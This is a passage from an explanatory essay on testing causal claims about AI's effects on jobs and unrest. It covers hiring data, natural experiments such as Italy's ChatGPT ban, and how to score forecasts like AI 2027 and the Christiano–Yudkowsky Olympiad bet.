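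Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result with the ADP records. Controlling for remote work only reduced their gap from 18 points to 15, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires when they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler take their hiring records mostly from LinkedIn profiles and identify juniors mainly by job title, while the payroll study uses age.

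The timing of the decline in junior hiring could rule out AI as the original cause, but it is also in dispute. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start to early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler, describing the same chart, date it to late 2022. The gap has kept widening since then, which seems to favour AI because AI has kept improving, but a single shock could also widen the gap for years. Suppose firms cut their intake of young workers by 20% in 2023 and kept it at that level. If a quarter of the 22-to-25 age group is replaced each year, employment in that group will be 5% lower after one year, 10% after two, and 20% only after four.

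Other studies don't settle the matter. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026). According to Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026), economists at the New York Fed concluded that remote work had contributed meaningfully to young graduates' difficulties, but that AI might matter more in future. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study of 110 economies, which found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

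Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked half the managers to imagine that their firm needed help with standardised tasks, and the other half to imagine complex ones. On a five-point scale, willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee was 0.54 points lower for the complex tasks. Because the researchers assigned the tasks at random, remote work can't explain this difference. The result supports the idea that AI threatens junior jobs mainly because juniors do simple work, but managers may not do what they say when they have a real position to fill.

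### No rise in graduate unemployment?

A 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu, which Rost and Stephany cite, found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American college graduates. This is compatible with the 19% employment gap, which measures something different. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a sales manager adds to the gap without being unemployed. Someone who stays at university or stops looking for work isn't counted as unemployed either.

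The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* finds that young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the workforce. Layoffs played little part, and the effect on overall unemployment was slight. The lack of a rise in unemployment is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass joblessness among graduates, but only weak evidence against an effect on hiring.

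The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* observes that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market. A common cause, such as a general slowdown in hiring, fits that pattern best. But AI could still have increased unemployment further among graduates, so the size of the rise in each group matters more than the fact that both rose.

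### Which comparison would separate them?

Software developers are highly exposed to both AI and remote work, and electricians to neither, so comparing them can't separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. That requires data on occupations exposed to only one of the two.

| | Less exposed to AI | More exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to do remotely | Electricians, janitors | Bank tellers, receptionists |
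| Easy to do remotely | Family therapists, lawyers | Software developers |

Hiring of young people should have fallen among bank tellers and receptionists if AI is the main cause, and among family therapists and lawyers if remote work is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations whether or not people could do the work remotely, which is evidence that AI has a separate effect. But few occupations are exposed to AI and unsuited to remote work, or suited to remote work and little exposed to AI. Only two occupations suited to remote work are among the fifth least exposed to AI.

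A better test would compare firms that have the same policy on remote work but got access to AI at different times, for reasons unrelated to hiring, to see which ones cut junior jobs. Orders to return to the office would provide a second test. If remote work caused the fall in junior hiring, hiring should recover in firms that bring their staff back, even if those firms keep using AI. Lambert and Schindler say that a proper test needs data on which firms use AI, in a sample where AI use doesn't simply follow remote work, and that such data don't yet exist on the scale of their study.

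Even then, the effects of remote work and AI may be hard to separate completely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI. If remote work led to job losses by making it easier to hand tasks to AI, researchers using a regression might attribute those losses to remote work, even though they would not have happened without AI. On present evidence, young people's job prospects have clearly worsened in many AI-exposed occupations, and AI has plausibly contributed, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause.

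### Local effects and national totals

All these studies compare parishes, towns, firms or occupations with one another. Such a comparison can't detect any effect that all of them share. Suppose that

change in one place = common effect + b × exposure of that place

Researchers can estimate b, the change per unit of exposure, by comparing places, but the common effect cancels out because it is the same everywhere. The national change is the common effect plus b times the average exposure, so they can't calculate it from b alone. The common effect could be large and have the opposite sign from b.

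In 2022 the two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP records. An 11% fall in those groups and a 10% rise elsewhere therefore leave total employment of that age group only about 2% lower. Some of the rise may come from young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. If exposed and other occupations each employed 100 young people, and 10 of them took other jobs instead of exposed ones, employment would be 90 in exposed occupations and 110 in the others. Employment would then be 18% lower in exposed occupations than in the others, although total employment would be unchanged.

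The comparison can also hide losses. If firms in every industry hired fewer young people while they waited to see what AI could do, both groups would shrink equally and the gap would stay the same. Similarly, the calculation about Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin assumes that robots had no common effect on all voters. Robots may have affected all voters, for instance by changing what the candidates talked about.

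Economists need a model of how places affect one another to estimate national effects from local ones. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used one in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the local employment rate by 0.39 percentage points relative to areas without robots. In their model, the national effect was smaller, about 0.2 points, because robots made goods cheaper for people elsewhere, who then bought more.

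The problem is worse for upheavals than for jobs. In Skocpol's account of revolutions, the breakdown of the state mattered as much as local revolts. All districts in a country share the same state, so a researcher could show that every town with AI-related job losses had more protests and still not know whether the government was in danger.

### Bans and outages

Comparing countries is one way to look for an effect common to a whole country. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April, which allowed a comparison with countries that still had access. The order came suddenly and for privacy reasons, so it probably had little to do with how Italian firms were performing.

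When only one country is affected, researchers often use synthetic control. They build an artificial comparison country from a weighted average of real ones, choosing the weights so that its past matches that of the affected country. Suppose that before the ban, programmers' output in Italy closely matched an average that gave Spain and France half the weight each. If output during the ban is 98 in Spain and 102 in France, output in the synthetic Italy is 100. If output in the real Italy is 90, the estimated effect of the ban is −10.

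To judge whether this could be chance, researchers run a placebo test. They pretend that each comparison country in turn had the ban, build a synthetic version of it from the others, and measure the gap between the two. With 19 comparison countries, there are 20 gaps including Italy's. If the ban did nothing and each country was equally likely to have the largest gap, Italy's would be the largest one time in 20. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the ban had no effect, therefore can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05. The usual threshold for significance is a p-value below 0.05, so the test could not meet it even if Italian output fell to zero.

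The lowest possible p-value depends on the number of countries, so more data from the same countries wouldn't lower it. Reaching 0.01 would require at least 99 comparison countries, many of which would be poor matches for Italy. A second country with a ban would help much more. There are 190 ways to choose two countries out of 20, so the lowest possible p-value would fall to about 0.005. But the two bans would have to be independent, and regulators tend to follow one another.

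*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, examined Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing code that more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries had posted on the website GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. In a later version with over 36,000 programmers, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because the results changed so much with the sample, they don't reliably show how much ChatGPT contributed.

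Because some people evaded the ban, the measured effect understates the effect of losing ChatGPT completely. If the ban only halved ChatGPT use, the full effect would be about twice the measured one, by the same logic as the soil instrument.

Outages are more frequent than bans. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded less stock while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that they were using it to decide on trades. An outage usually hits every country at once, so researchers have to compare hours with and without service, or heavy users with light ones. They also need to know why the service failed, because if unusually high demand caused the outage, those hours would have differed from others even without it.

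Short interruptions can show whether people rely on AI, which tests the first two links of the chain. They are nearly useless for testing the later links, because firms don't hire juniors in response to an afternoon's outage, and even four weeks is too short for most firms to change their hiring plans. Removing AI also doesn't simply reverse the effects of introducing it, since a firm that has already lost its junior staff can't do without AI as easily as one that never had it. A ban could test for job loss or unrest only if it lasted for years and people obeyed it.

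### What a few attacks can show

Two recent attacks on driverless cars resemble machine-breaking but are not good evidence of anger about lost jobs. In February 2024, a crowd gathered for Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown wrecked and burned a taxi operated by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles burned several more during protests against immigration raids. A researcher who coded every burned robot taxi as unrest caused by AI would be assuming the causal link the study was meant to test.

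It is also hard to tell from so few episodes whether such unrest is growing. Suppose there were two attacks in one year and five in the next. If the underlying rate had not changed, five or more of the seven would fall in the second year 23% of the time. And if the number of driverless cars had doubled over the same period, attacks per car would have risen by only a quarter.

Suppose unrest is twice as common in cities that lost many jobs to AI as in an equally large group of cities that did not. A researcher would need about 70 independent episodes of unrest to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In practice the researcher would need more, because protesters imitate one another, as they did in 1830, so the episodes would not be fully independent.

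Researchers can still learn from a handful of episodes by studying each one closely. Court records helped historians establish that the Swing rioters were farm workers and local craftsmen. Similar records for people who attack AI companies or their machines could show whether they had lost work, whether AI contributed to the loss, and what they said they wanted before journalists suggested a motive to them.

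## Using forecasts to test causal claims

The methods described so far deal with events whose outcome the researcher already knows, so the researcher can keep adjusting an explanation until it fits. Recording a forecast before the event prevents this. Epoch AI's comparison of trend curves only imitated a forecast, because its analysts chose the curves after seeing the scores.

A forecast, however early it is made, helps to choose between causal theories only if the theories imply different probabilities for the outcome. Suppose one theory is that AI progress comes from computing power and another is that it comes from better data. If supporters of both predict in January, with equal confidence, that AI models will score higher in December, a higher score favours neither theory.

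Failed forecasts also need to stay on the record, because journalists tend to interview the forecasters who were right. If 100 commentators each make an independent prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, the probability that at least one is right is 99.4%.

### The logarithmic score

A common way to grade a forecast is the logarithmic score:

score = log₂(probability given to what happened)

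A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores −0.32, and one who gave 40% scores −1.32. Zero is a perfect score. The difference between two theories' scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

score of A − score of B = log₂(P(outcome if A) / P(outcome if B))

Here the difference is one unit, called a bit, which means the event was twice as probable under the first theory as under the second. If the event had not happened, the result would have favoured the second theory by three to one, because the probability of that outcome was 20% under the first theory and 60% under the second.

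The logarithmic score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of −0.88 for forecasting 70%, but −1.10 for forecasting 90%.

Many public predictions can't be scored this way because they come without a probability. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts and judges whether each one came true. It rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so he scored −1.32. Someone who had given it 1% would have scored −0.01, having assigned the actual outcome a probability of 99%, about 2.5 times his 40%.

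### Ten successes or one

Suppose a theory gives each of ten predictions a 60% chance, a rival theory gives each 30%, and all ten come true. If the predictions are independent, the evidence favours the first theory by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to one. If all ten depend on the same fact, the first success guarantees the other nine, so the ratio is only two to one. Most sets of predictions fall somewhere in between, including those about the overlapping measures of the 2024 speed-up.

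More predictions won't necessarily help to distinguish two theories. Suppose the theories differ only in how likely they make fast AI progress, with the first giving it twice the probability that the second does. Even the results of a hundred predictions about benchmarks, revenue and chip sales could then never favour the first theory by more than two to one.

### Forecasting civil wars two years ahead

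Political scientists have long scored forecasts of upheaval. The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, built a model to identify countries at risk two years in advance. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues count three kinds of event as instability: civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, and sudden collapses of a government or a democracy. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003.

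They compared 117 of these with stable countries from the same region and year, and tried many possible predictors. Four remained:

| Predictor | Comparison | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Type of government | Partial democracy with bitter factions, against full autocracy | 37 times as high |
| Conflict nearby | Four or more neighbours with armed conflict, against fewer | 22 times as high |
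| Infant mortality | 75th percentile, against 25th | 6.6 times as high |
| State discrimination against a minority | Present, against absent | 1.9 times as high |

The model correctly classified just over 80% of both the unstable and the stable cases. But fewer than 80% of its warnings would be right across all country-years (one country in one year), because only about 2% of them were unstable, compared with a quarter of the cases in these samples.

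A tougher test covered the whole world from 1995 to 2004. For each year, Goldstone and colleagues estimated the model using only data from earlier years, then flagged the 20% of countries with the highest predicted risk.

| | Instability two years later | No instability |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model correctly predicted 18 of 21 outbreaks, but 93% of its warnings were false alarms. Always predicting stability would have been right 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the model, so the share of correct predictions is a poor measure for rare events. The model's logarithmic score is far better than that of a forecast that gives every country the same risk. Outbreaks followed 7.2% of its warnings and only 0.3% of the other cases. Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings, since Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the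 countries entering the top tenth for risk become unstable within five years.

The test wasn't a true forecast, though, because the researchers estimated the weights from earlier data but had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003. Those data included 17 of the 21 outbreaks. The model flagged three of the other four, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found that the model's accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the period used to test it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time, and they warn against treating successful prediction as proof of a mechanism.

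### Predicting without knowing the cause

A falling barometer predicts storms, but holding its needle still would not prevent one. Infant mortality may predict instability in the same way. Suppose half of all countries have weak governments, and 80% of those countries have high infant mortality, compared with 20% of countries with strong governments. Unrest breaks out in 10% of the weakly governed countries and 1% of the others, regardless of their infant mortality. Unrest will then follow in 8.2% of countries with high infant mortality and 2.8% of the rest. Infant mortality is a useful predictor here, but a vaccination campaign that reduced it without strengthening the government would not prevent any unrest.

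A predictor can also be an early stage of the outcome. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the data behind "factions" partly recorded political violence, so the model was using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence, which barely changed the effect of factions. This answers Vreeland's objection fairly well, but it doesn't rule out a third factor, such as an economic shock, that first divides politicians and later leads to war.

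Goldstone and colleagues write that prediction isn't explanation, but they also suggest that governments could reduce the risk by discouraging factionalism, which would work only if factionalism is a cause. Whether it is a cause or only a predictor hardly matters for deciding where to send observers or food aid, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to reform.

### Turchin's decade of unrest

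Peter Turchin, who also worked on the Seshat study of moralizing gods, made the best-known forecast of unrest in a rich country. In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, he predicted that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. As Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain, the forecast used an index of political stress:

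stress = popular discontent × competition among elites × weakness of the state

Discontent rises when wages fall relative to GDP per head, when more people live in cities, and when more people are in their twenties. Competition rises when a growing elite has to share limited income and government posts. The third part is government debt relative to GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Because the index is the product of these three parts, it doubles if each rises by 26%.

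Turchin and Korotayev compared the forecast with counts of riots and anti-government demonstrations up to 2018. In the United States, both became about ten times as frequent after 2010. The pattern was the same in Britain, and unrest also rose sharply in France, Italy and Spain. The forecast had gone against a decades-long decline in unrest. They concluded that the forecast was accurate, and Turchin told VICE that "the theory that made this prediction was validated, rather than me."

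How much Turchin's successful forecast supports his theory depends on what others would have predicted. Riots had become so rare by 2010 that anyone who expected a return to normal levels would also have forecast a rise. If "likely" means 75% and such a person would have given a rise a 60% chance, Turchin's success favours his theory by only 1.25 to one. In *Peter Turchin’s empty prophecies*, Davies (2023) says Turchin "lucked out" and points out that the 2008 financial crisis and political polarisation were already dividing America when he wrote.

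Davies quotes another argument from the same letter, that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev treat this 50-year cycle as separate from the stress index. The cycle and the index both predicted more unrest, so even a perfectly accurate forecast couldn't show which was right. An outsider also couldn't have checked the index in 2010. Turchin writes in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (2020) that the model was ready by then, but he didn't publish its details until a 2013 article.

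The similar timing in five countries is another problem. Turchin and Korotayev had complete models for only two of them, and they accept that modern societies are too connected to count as independent cases. A shock that hit all five, such as the financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, would explain the timing at least as well as slow national trends that happened to mature together.

The forecast's dates have also shifted. The 2020 assessment scored it on 2010 to 2020, but Turchin's *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* (2026) describes it as a prediction about the 2020s. A forecast that can succeed in either decade is easier to get right. Turchin did publish a more precise forecast in January 2017, after people challenged him to offer numbers, using a count of political violence from his earlier research. He argued then that he and his critics would learn more from a prediction that could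 clearly fail, and that is correct whatever the numbers turn out to be.

ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021), written by a historian, accuses Turchin's whole field, "cliodynamics", of adopting the worst habits of data-driven political science without most of its virtues. Goldstone (2023) defends the stress index in *A review essay on End Times*. He says it explains dozens of past crises better than any alternative, and cites the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol as a sign that its warnings were sound. Goldstone invented the first version of the index and admits that he is not an objective reviewer.

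Goldstone also led the work on the instability model, and his two models would have given very different forecasts for the United States. The instability model classed every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a full democracy, which implies low risk. The United States had no civil war or collapse of democracy between 2010 and 2020, so it had no outbreak by that model's definition, but unrest rose sharply by Turchin's measure. Both models can be considered successful because they count different things. A fair comparison would have required both to forecast the same event.

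### AI 2027 after its first year

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to be right. If a scenario has twenty details, and each has a 90% chance of coming true given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them come true is only 12%. A scenario this detailed will probably be wrong somewhere, so grading it requires a measure other than whether every detail came true.

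AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of progress with that in the scenario. A value of 1 means that a measure advanced as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
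| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Pace of METR's time horizon at 80% success | 1 | 1.04 |

The time horizon's pace is only 0.66 when measured against the curve that the project originally displayed, which contained an error. Overall, the project estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and averaging within each category first keeps them from dominating the result. This is a reasonable way to handle correlated predictions, though the project chose the weights after the results were in.

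The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a later reply in the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this figure mostly reflects a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, rather than slow growth since then. The grader also says that revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation is now roughly on track.

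A pace of 65% is hard to interpret without another forecast to compare it with. On SWE-bench Verified, someone who predicted no change from the starting score of 72% would have missed by 2.5 points, while the scenario missed by 10.5. On revenue, a prediction of no change would have been much less accurate than the scenario. The project could have registered a simple extrapolation of each trend alongside its own predictions, to show whether the scenario was more accurate.

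Even if all the scenario's predictions for 2025 had come true, they would have been weak evidence for its central causal claim, that AI will speed up its own development. Someone who thinks chips and money drive progress could have predicted much the same year. The two views' predictions differ later, because the scenario has progress accelerating sharply in 2027 once AI automates programming. The project's method for revising its forecast also assumes that the scenario is right about the course of progress, if not its speed. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid advance to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. If AI does little to speed up its own development, that advance may never happen.

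### What expert panels got wrong

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted AI's results on several tests. In 2025 FRI compared their forecasts with what had happened. Three of the questions were about scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

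| Test | Experts' probability for the actual result | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the ratios favours the experts by 65 to one. But all four results depend on how fast language models improved in general, so someone who expected faster progress would have done better on every question. If the four questions are almost the same test, the true ratio is closer to four to one.

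This shows whose expectations were more accurate, not why AI improved. An expert could have expected high scores because of growing budgets, better data or new training methods. FRI also found little connection between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term danger they saw in AI.

According to the AI Futures Project, respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting shouldn't lead forecasters as a group to change their views much.

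Epoch AI adds that two people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about real work. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. Another year of benchmark scores may therefore do little to settle their disagreement, but a forecast about how much paid work AI completes might settle it.

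### Gradual or sudden?

In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Christiano expected a series of slightly weaker systems to come before the one that transformed the world, each with large economic effects, because companies would compete to exploit every improvement. He had earlier proposed testing this by whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Yudkowsky thought AI could cross a threshold and become vastly more capable before the economy had changed much.

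Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find an earlier event on which they disagreed, and settled on the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance that AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at no more than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

The result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. Someone who began with even odds between the two forecasters should move to 67% or more for Yudkowsky. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to one, because the same figures imply a 92% chance of failure for Christiano and 84% for Yudkowsky. Success was therefore much stronger evidence than failure would have been.

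It was less informative about whether progress is sudden, because a gold medal by 2025 requires fast progress, which can still be smooth. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems, far longer than students get. A year later, new models scored 35 within the normal time limit. The change from silver to gold makes this look more like a jump than it was, because a single point separates the two medals.

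The probabilities also didn't follow closely from the theories. A believer in gradual progress could have given 30% by expecting a steeper trend. FRI's experts gave nearly the same figure as Christiano without necessarily sharing his view. The superforecasters' 2.3% did worse than Christiano's 8%, and the gap was wider than the one between his forecast and Yudkowsky's 16%. A better bet would have been on the largest gain in a single year, measured in years of progress on a test with partial credit. Christiano's economic test fits the dispute best, but it may not resolve until the answer is no longer useful.

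### If compute growth halves

A forecaster can believe a conditional forecast, such as "if compute growth halves, capability will be lower", without believing that compute has any effect on capability. In the compute-slowdown model described earlier, however, compute does drive capability.

In an invented example, investors have a 60% chance of staying confident in AI and a 40% chance of losing confidence. If they stay confident, there is a 10% chance that compute growth halves and a 20% chance that capability ends up low. If they lose confidence, those chances rise to 75% and 80%. Low capability becomes more likely because investors who lose confidence also stop paying for researchers and data. Compute itself has no effect on capability in this example.

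Suppose that compute growth halves. The chance that investors have lost confidence rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.06), or 83%, and the chance of low capability is 0.83 × 80% + 0.17 × 20%, or 70%. If compute growth doesn't halve, the chance of low capability is only 29%. The forecast is correct even though slower compute growth is only a sign of low capability and doesn't cause it. Low capability could also cause slower compute growth, if laboratories buy fewer chips because their models are disappointing.

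A forecast about an effect has to specify what causes the condition. "If a laboratory draws lots and halves the compute of the chosen teams, those teams will make less progress than the others" tests the effect of compute, because a lottery has no connection with investors' mood. Outside a laboratory, the chip-factory fire mentioned earlier is a rougher substitute for the lottery.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If compute growth never halves, nobody learns whether a forecast of what would happen after a halving was right. A forecaster who makes ten of them may get a score for only two.

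### A forecast that would separate two drivers

We can turn the return-to-office test of junior hiring suggested earlier into a forecast that separates the effect of AI from that of remote work. The probabilities below are invented.

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | In occupations exposed to both AI and remote work, juniors' share of new hires rises by at least one percentage point more in firms that end remote work than in similar firms that keep it |
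| Date | Firms that change policy in 2027, with hiring compared between 2026 and 2028 and a verdict by June 2029 |
| Probability if remote work is the main driver | 60% |
| Probability if AI is the main driver | 20% |
| Probability if a general hiring slump is the main driver | 20% |
| Void if | Fewer than 100 firms change policy, the hiring records stop, or the two groups' use of AI diverges before the policy changes |

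If the event happens, that favours remote work over AI by three to one, while its absence favours AI by two to one. The event is equally likely under AI and a general slump, so separating those two needs a different forecast. If remote work is the main driver, each forecast like this one gives about 0.55 bits of evidence for it over AI on average, so reaching odds of 20 to one would take around eight independent forecasts.

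The choice of firms matters as much as the numbers. A firm may call its staff back to the office because it already plans to hire trainees, in which case the plan causes both the return and the hiring. A better test would use firms whose new owners impose the same office rule on every company they buy.

The conditions for voiding the forecast should cover failures of the test, such as missing data, and never an outcome that is more likely under one theory than another. Voiding the forecast whenever junior hiring fell across the economy, for example, would exclude many of the futures in which AI had the largest effect.
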